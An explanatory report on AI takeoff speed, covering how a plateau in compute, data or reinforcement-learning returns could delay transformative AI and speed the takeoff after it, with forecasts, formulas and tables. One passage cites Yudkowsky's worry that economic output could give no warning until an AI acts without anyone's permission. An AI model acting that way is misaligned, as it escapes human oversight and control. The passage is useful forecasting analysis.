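# AI takeoff speed after a plateau: whether the saturation of current methods delays or accelerates transformative AI

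## What takeoff, plateau and paradigm mean

Takeoff is the rise from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A timeline is the date at which a given level of AI arrives. These debates focus mostly on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. When it arrives and how fast takeoff is are separate questions. A plateau is a period in which capability grows much more slowly than before because the inputs to AI development stop growing or stop producing gains. A plateau can delay transformative AI and still make takeoff faster.

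If the present way of building AI stalled for ten years, transformative AI would probably arrive later. But chip factories could keep producing during those years, and a research group that then found a better method could immediately run it on far more hardware than exists now. Progress would then be faster than if there had been no delay. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises an early form of this argument, which Sandberg had worked out with Carl Shulman.

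### How developers build current systems

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can also use more calculation at inference, when the finished model answers a question, by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning or try several solutions and keep the best. This usually raises accuracy on hard problems. Pretraining,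 reinforcement learning and inference all use compute, the amount of calculation available or used, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

This combination is the current paradigm, meaning the basic method developers use to build AI systems. Improvements within a paradigm are easy to put on the same scale as hardware. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* multiply compute by the quality of the algorithms to get "effective compute", so a laboratory with ten times the compute and a training recipe three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. A new paradigm would be harder to put on that scale. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects one that learns very differently from language models, and he thinks today's curves of performance against compute are no guide to it. Whether a change counts as a large improvement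 or a new paradigm is a matter of judgement.

### Date and speed

A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years. Since either kind can come early or late, there are four combinations.

*AI 2027* describes an early and fast arrival. In its forecast scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence follow within months of each other in 2027. An early and slow arrival would look more like recent years. Language models would improve steadily, take on some kinds of office work well before others, and need several years to get from human level to far past it. OpenAI has moved towards a similar view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company no longer expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one dramatic moment.

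Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes a late and slow arrival. He expects AI to transform the world later this century through a "soft takeoff", with many sectors of society adjusting together to incremental advances. Byrnes also expects a late arrival, but a fast one. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, guesses that something else will in 5 to 25 years, and expects a very sharp rise once it begins to work.

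Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same two-by-two matrix in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is a stock of an input, usually compute, that nobody can turn into capability until someone finds a missing ingredient. If Altman's reasoning holds, a later arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely.

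### Ways of measuring the speed

Writers on takeoff disagree about which period to measure and where to put the boundaries between speeds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Kokotajlo restates these categories in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition, though many later writers would call it slow.

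In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that does not require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a somewhat weaker AI will precede a very powerful one. Despite the name, he argues, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. People live through years of upheaval before superintelligence exists, whereas in a fast takeoff life stays fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

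*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the threshold with some arithmetic. If AI output is simply added to human output and triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output, since 100 + 100 then becomes 100 + 300. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total grew from roughly 101 to 200 over those years, and ordinary human growth carries it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow by Christiano's test, although AI output went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, because the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would have come before it.

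Kokotajlo checked estimates of gross world product for accelerations faster than Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. A similar acceleration probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records for both periods are sparse. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases, so a fast takeoff in this sense would be faster, relative to the growth before it, than anything in well-documented economic history.

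Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, has objected to both parts of Christiano's proposal. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he accepted "sooner" only relative to the moment when superintelligence comes within reach. Measured from the present, the slow curve may well reach its high point later than the fast one. He is right that the two scenarios need not reach superintelligence on the same date. But a slow takeoff could also make that date earlier, because useful intermediate systems would speed up the research that leads to stronger ones. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word "slow" makes readers think "late", when a smooth takeoff might on average finish earlier. Yudkowsky also objects to using world output as the yardstick. Regulation and slow adoption could hold output on its old trend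 until an AI became able to act without anyone's permission, in which case output would give no warning.

The compute-centric slides distinguish capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI itself improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world grows). A plateau affects capabilities first. Christiano's test measures impact, and the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years is also about impact.

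Tom Davidson timed capability more directly. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Conditional on AGI by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten, but warned that the numbers were not robust. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. Because his measure starts well below human level, the same forecast is a takeoff of about three years by his measure and less than one year by a measure that starts at human level. The blog compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

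### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom also offered a rough account of what sets the pace. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives it as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent. It comes from researchers, their funding and, later, the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get a further gain from a given effort. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement. Bostrom expects effort to increase as AI nears human level and attracts investment, and to increase much faster after what he calls crossover, the point beyond which the system contributes most of its own improvement.

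Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put the relation into symbols. Let *I* be intelligence and let optimisation power be α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β that of outside researchers. With a constant recalcitrance *k*,

d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well, because researchers and machines make the easy discoveries first. If it rises linearly, numerator and denominator grow together, the rate settles towards a constant, and intelligence increases along a straight line. There is no explosion, even though the system is still improving itself.

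The result therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which the formula doesn't specify. Intelligence also has no agreed unit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only". One of Bostrom's example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

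In the chapter, Bostrom suggests that the recalcitrance of algorithms could be very low if someone discovers a single last key insight when much else is ready. Before the discovery, recalcitrance would look very high, because a lot of effort would produce little progress. The missing insight would explain both the plateau and the fast takeoff after it. A participant in the reading group's discussion answered that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project, whether or not it involved intelligence.

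### Three kinds of plateau

Progress from a method that runs out is usually pictured as an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near a ceiling. A standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100 passes, at equal intervals, through about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98. Early on, each value is several times the last, so the growth looks exponential. It is also hard to tell the height of the ceiling from the early values. A curve with the same starting point and a ceiling of 1,000 would run 2, 13, 90, and at the second value the two curves are almost indistinguishable. A field can keep up a steady trend if a new method starts its climb while the old one is levelling off, and a plateau appears when the new method is late.

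People use the word plateau for at least three situations, however, and only some of them involve a method at its ceiling.

Compute may stop growing because money, electricity or chips run short. Another tenfold increase would still improve results with the current method, but nobody can supply it. Progress then depends on better algorithms. Little idle hardware accumulates, so a later breakthrough would have little to use beyond the hardware already running.

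More compute may stop producing large gains. For example, an increase in model size that once added ten points to a test score might now add two. If existing systems earn enough for investors to keep funding data centres, hardware accumulates that a better method could later use. If they don't, construction slows and compute stops growing too.

A needed idea may also be missing, in which case systems can keep improving at whatever their training rewards while some important ability stays out of reach. Byrnes's example is writing a business plan, founding the company and bringing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. This situation leaves the most room for an overhang, since by assumption everything except the idea is in place, but one has to explain why the stock lay idle. One objection, from another comment under the reading-group summary, is that a project approaching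 human level would already have bought extra hardware if it was cheap and useful. The reply there is that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, but the same commenter concedes that the suddenness would then need explaining.

A flat test score is compatible with all of these. A much larger training run would show whether compute was the constraint, but not whether the method's returns have run out or it needs a new idea. Researchers may be unable to tell those two apart until somebody has the idea.

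### Jumps and changes of slope

A discontinuity is a jump above the level that the earlier trend predicted. A change of slope is a lasting change in the pace. Take an invented capability score that has been rising by ten points a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Jump in year 3 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
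| Slope doubles after year 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Plateau, then catch-up | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 160 |

The jump adds three years of ordinary progress at once, putting the score 30 points above trend, and growth then returns to its old pace. When the slope doubles, no single year stands out, but the score matches the one in the jump case by year 5 and passes it in year 6. Someone who saw only the year 5 score could not tell which had happened.

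In the last row, progress stops for three years, then a replacement method raises the score from 120 to 160. This is a 40-point jump relative to a trend fitted to the flat years, but it isn't a discontinuity relative to the trend from before the plateau, which would also have reached 160 by then. People would still experience four years of progress at the earlier rate during year 6.

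## What could stop the current way of building AI from improving

Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Developers kept up that pace by spending more, buying better chips and making training runs longer. None of these trends can continue at its recent rate indefinitely. Even if compute keeps growing, a shortage of text or weak returns from reinforcement learning could make each increase improve models less. Most forecasters who expect a slowdown think it will start between 2027 and 2030, and figures from late 2026 allow a partial check on those forecasts.

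### Chips

A better chip does more calculation for the same money or electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that calculation per dollar improves about 1.35x a year, with a confidence interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. In a 2024 study, it found that peak calculation per watt rose 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024.

More recent figures for OpenAI are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the electrical capacity of the company's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, their computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a common unit, to about 1.7 million. Computing power per gigawatt therefore rose from about 0.5 million H100-equivalents to 0.9 million, or roughly 1.34x a year. Epoch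 calculated computing power from chip specifications, so the ratio describes the chips' peak performance, not their performance in use.

Smaller transistors explain only part of such gains. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives figures for Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a Blackwell package about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, but the package holds two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Each die does only about 1.25 times the work of an H100, and the rest of the gain comes from the second die. Calculation per dollar still roughly doubled in two years, because a complete system cost about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell package.

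Lower numerical precision has helped too. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but developers can halve the precision only a few times before the numbers become too coarse to be useful. One commenter under Nesov's post expects growth in computation per square millimetre of silicon to slow from about 1.35x a year to 1.2x. Someone replied that gains shouldn't be dismissed as one-time, since Moore's law, the long-running increase in transistors per chip, was probably a succession of such gains.

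High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins dies and memory into one unit, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, but logic dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026. The commenter who expects slower chip progress estimates that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. Production could therefore grow by taking over existing lines. Once AI has taken over those lines, growth will depend on how quickly companies build new factories.

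Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed from its peak. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin to count. By contrast, shipments by Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. With sales growing 2.5x a year, the world's stock of chips is still rising quickly.

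### Money and construction time

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that cautious investors and longer construction times would together slow the growth of compute. Because nobody knows what a cluster a thousand times larger would earn, investors are likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models reach customers, and look at the revenue before paying for the next increase. How long they wait depends on the lead time, the period between planning a model and deploying it. Lead times grow with scale because larger projects need slower kinds of construction.

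| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

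Edelman and Ho conclude from these estimates that each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year of lead time, although they also give eight months as their central figure and call four months plausible. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing at about 2.2x a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would appear around 2030 on that trend, but the longer lead times would push it to around 2035 because the delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

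The forecast concerns a laboratory's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share. Lead times might also turn out shorter. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and builders can apply for permits before they have funding. Better benchmarks might let investors judge what a model is worth before it goes on sale. Edelman and Ho considered these possibilities and still expected a slowdown.

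So far, spending has grown faster than the forecast's starting rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* for November 2026 puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it is a weak test of the lead times. The table lists lead times of two or three years for this level of spending, so many projects that began after the forecast are still unfinished. No laboratory has reached the scale that would require factories that take four or five years to build.

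Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that nearly $50 billion of debt financed an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. Another $15.2 billion of debt funded five data centres, which several developers could build at the same time. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose steeply in 2026.

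Suppliers took on some of the lenders' risk, though. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection paid 8.5% interest, against 5.75% for the largest protected portion, partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The case shows that lenders will provide money ahead of revenue when a large supplier backs the debt, but suppliers can back only a limited amount.

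Revenue growth has so far given them reason to continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

The leading laboratories' computing power would also grow more slowly once they could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. If two companies with a 20% share continued at those rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than chip production.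 Sustaining 4x growth would require annual investment in AI infrastructure to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

If investment stopped growing, computing power would still increase for years, because new chips would add to the stock and each generation would be better than the last. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been rising about 3.55x a year, and their cost about 2.35x. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not expect unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would rise only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022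 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

A commenter who models silicon supply rather than budgets gets growth of 1.56x a year, because factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. According to a calculation in a reply, removing those margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. Both estimates imply a large slowdown, and they differ mainly in how much production grows after investment levels off.

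In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on the growth of training runs. It judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would need about 6 GW, while single campuses might reach 1–5 GW, so developers would have to divide the largest runs among several sites or build new power stations. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That growth gives no sign yet that a lack of power has stopped the largest projects.

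### The length of a training run

Developers can also get more training compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year across 38 leading language models released since 2020. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This source of growth has an economic limit. A long run has to start early, with the chips and methods available on that date, and a competitor who waits can use better ones. Suppose that a model must be ready on a fixed date *D* and that training lasts *T* years. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

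*T* × e^(*r*(*D* − *T*))

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so *r* is ln(4.05), or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training times reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

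If algorithms improved only 2x a year, the same formula would give a limit of about 12 months, so a slowdown in research would make longer runs worthwhile again. Developers can also make up for the lost growth by using more chips at once, in larger clusters or across several sites. Epoch adds that engineers can connect newly bought chips to a run already under way, which weakens the case for waiting. It is hard to tell whether leading models have already reached the limit, because Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

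Physics sets a more distant limit. During training, a network must finish one adjustment before it starts the next, and each takes some minimum time. Beyond a certain point, processing more text in parallel no longer helps much. Epoch estimated in 2024 that, with the hardware then available, these limits would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the largest run it thought feasible by 2030.

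### Text

Language models learn mostly from human writing, which grows far more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. After adding images, audio and video, and allowing for quality and some repetition, Epoch expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words and word fragments) to be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. At the low end, data would run short before power or chips did.

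Nesov expects the shortage around 2028 or 2029, because recent model designs need more text. Many developers now use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of the network for each token. They reach a given quality with less compute but learn best from a larger dataset. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use for a token) multiplied by the number of tokens. An influential earlier result put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model that uses one thirty-second of its network at a time, Nesov thinks 240 is plausible. At that ratio,

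tokens needed = √(240 × compute ÷ 6)

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, on the $140 billion system of 2028, would need about 1,400 trillion tokens.

By comparison, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two prominent models released in 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. In a 2023 experiment, repeating a dataset up to about five times worked nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text, and some benefit remained up to about 15 repetitions. Five passes would stretch 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 run would need. For the later run, a developer would need 100 trillion tokens and would have to repeat them 14 times. Nesov's total is much smaller than Epoch's mainly because he counts text that developers have collected and filtered, while Epoch starts from everything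 on the indexed web.

Commenters disagree about how much repeating data can help. The 2023 experiment used datasets of under a trillion tokens. One commenter argues that a much larger dataset may already repeat itself in substance, because descriptions of 10,000 churches teach a model little more about churches than a few hundred would. Another replies that extra text keeps helping because rare facts and ideas might appear only once in 100 billion tokens, and a model needs to see them several times before it learns them.

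Developers have some ways around the shortage of training text. They can activate more of the network, since a model that activates 1/8 of it needs about half as many tokens per parameter as one that activates 1/32. They can also train on video, generate synthetic text with existing models, or put the spare compute into reinforcement learning. People learn language from far less text than these models do, so the shortage is specific to the current method. A method that needed as little data as people do would remove the limit, but nobody can say when researchers will find one.

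### Returns on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning became an important source of progress when gains from larger pretraining runs slowed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that it is an inefficient replacement. In October 2025 he estimated that reinforcement-learning compute must rise about a hundredfold to match the gain from a tenfold rise in inference compute.

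He starts from two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought). Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, change as compute increases roughly a hundredfold. The score rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute. The second line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Results for o3, the next model, are similar, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

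Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that getting the same improvement from inference would take about 1,000 times as much compute. Using his ratio, Ord estimates that getting it from reinforcement learning would take about a million times as much.

Such poor returns did little harm at first because companies were using very little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. By July 2025, the two used about equal compute for xAI's Grok 4, judging by a chart from the company. At that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord concludes that the cheap gains are nearly over and that developers will have to rely more on inference, which, unlike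 training, they pay for every time somebody uses the model.

In 2026 he said he expected little slowing that year but appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He thought companies could still scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it reached the scale of pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also acknowledged that a new way of scaling might appear. He thought benchmarks could hide some of the slowdown, because companies concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check and some tests ignore the cost of long answers.

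The ratio is uncertain because it comes from a few charts, mostly about one mathematics exam, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. It also assumes the training method stays the same. If reinforcement learning improved at close to the 3x a year that Epoch estimates for algorithms, its efficiency would increase tenfold about every two years without additional hardware.

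Nesov also questions whether reinforcement learning teaches models much that is new. He cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had only a few attempts at a problem. The original models caught up somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, and further training did not raise the number they needed. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. If so, pretraining would limit what models can solve. Nesov treats the question as open and expects an answer by 2028.

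Some later results fit that picture poorly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Systems that could only solve familiar competition problems more reliably would be unlikely to contribute much to research. But the underlying pretrained models had also improved, so the figures don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

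If Ord is right that progress will depend on inference, the supply of inference matters more. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026. The raw computing capacity of chips grew 2.6x, and improvements in memory and in the links between chips account for much of the difference. At 4.6x a year, capacity takes about three years to grow a hundredfold, the increase that moved o1 from 20% to 80%. Each task would get that full increase only if the number of tasks stayed the same, but demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so each task gets less.

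### Whether a plateau is visible

No general plateau in AI capability is visible as of November 2026. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best score among models without such reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so continuing the trend would give about 165 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 166.

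Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, gives 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The eight-point difference from the September figure is not a reliable measure of progress, because Epoch introduced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November and earlier scores can change when it recalculates. GPT-4, for example, scores 122 on Globaia's chart and 126 in Epoch's earlier table. A safer conclusion is that the newest models show no levelling off.

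That does not refute the forecasts, most of which concern 2027 or later. A slowdown in chip supply could also begin well before it shows up in benchmark scores. One commenter under Nesov's post guesses that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed, because researchers would first learn to use their existing resources better.

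An index can also rise while models still lack an ability it doesn't measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch would have to repeat the test with later models to learn whether performance on such work has stalled or is improving from a low level.

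## How a plateau delays transformative AI

How long a plateau delays transformative AI depends on whether the plateau comes from slower growth in compute or from a missing idea. Forecasters can use economic models of research to roughly estimate the delay from slower compute growth. For a missing idea, they have little evidence except the dates of earlier discoveries.

### From compute to time horizon

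METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by time horizon. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months, while compute grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach longer horizons if compute growth slowed.

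They divide a developer's research compute into training compute *C*, which produces the finished model, and experimental compute *E*, which researchers use to try out ideas. A multiplier *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. The horizon *Y* depends on effective compute alone:

*Y* = F(*AC*)

For algorithmic progress they use a standard equation from the economics of research:

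d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ is the strength of the effect of extra experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, that rate falls as *A* rises. Algorithms can improve at a steady percentage rate only if *E*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β, which means that

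growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total, so

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. OpenAI's research compute and the horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ is constant. The growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, and if one halves, so does the other. These are exponential rates, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.

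Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much training compute and unchanged algorithms would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as much research compute would make it nearly eight times as long once algorithms had improved in response. A slowdown in compute therefore limits both training runs and the experiments that improve them, and the two effects are similar in size. If budgets stopped growing and better chips alone increased compute, at the 1.4x a year that Nesov expects, the horizon would double about every two and a third years.

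### Testing the relation

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a log-log plot of horizon against training compute should be a rising straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They mostly inferred horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

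They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (an R² of 0.906), but the trend flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Developers of the models that METR tracks probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Adjusting for this difference raised the R² to 0.949.

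The fit is good, but two families of models are not much evidence, and the remaining curvature has a large effect on the forecast. Letting γ fall as compute rises increased the R² only to 0.972, but it lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

### How long the delay would be

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It then holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate and assumes that chips keep improving as before. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

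A slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2027 still arrives on time, one due in 2029 arrives a year late, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an AI system as having the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, so its success rate decays exponentially with the task's length. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace.

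Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. A horizon of one work month, about 167 hours, is then 3.4 doublings away. Under Ord's model, the system's 80% horizon would be about five hours, so a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is five doublings away.

| Months until a one-month horizon | At 50% reliability | At 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13.5 | 20 |
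| Compute growth halves now | 27 | 40 |
| Compute growth halves after a year | 15 | 28 |

If compute growth halves after a year, the 50% milestone comes less than two months later and the 80% milestone eight months later. Transformative AI probably has to complete long tasks with high reliability, so a compute slowdown could delay it by years even if it barely affected the next few milestones.

### What has changed since the forecast

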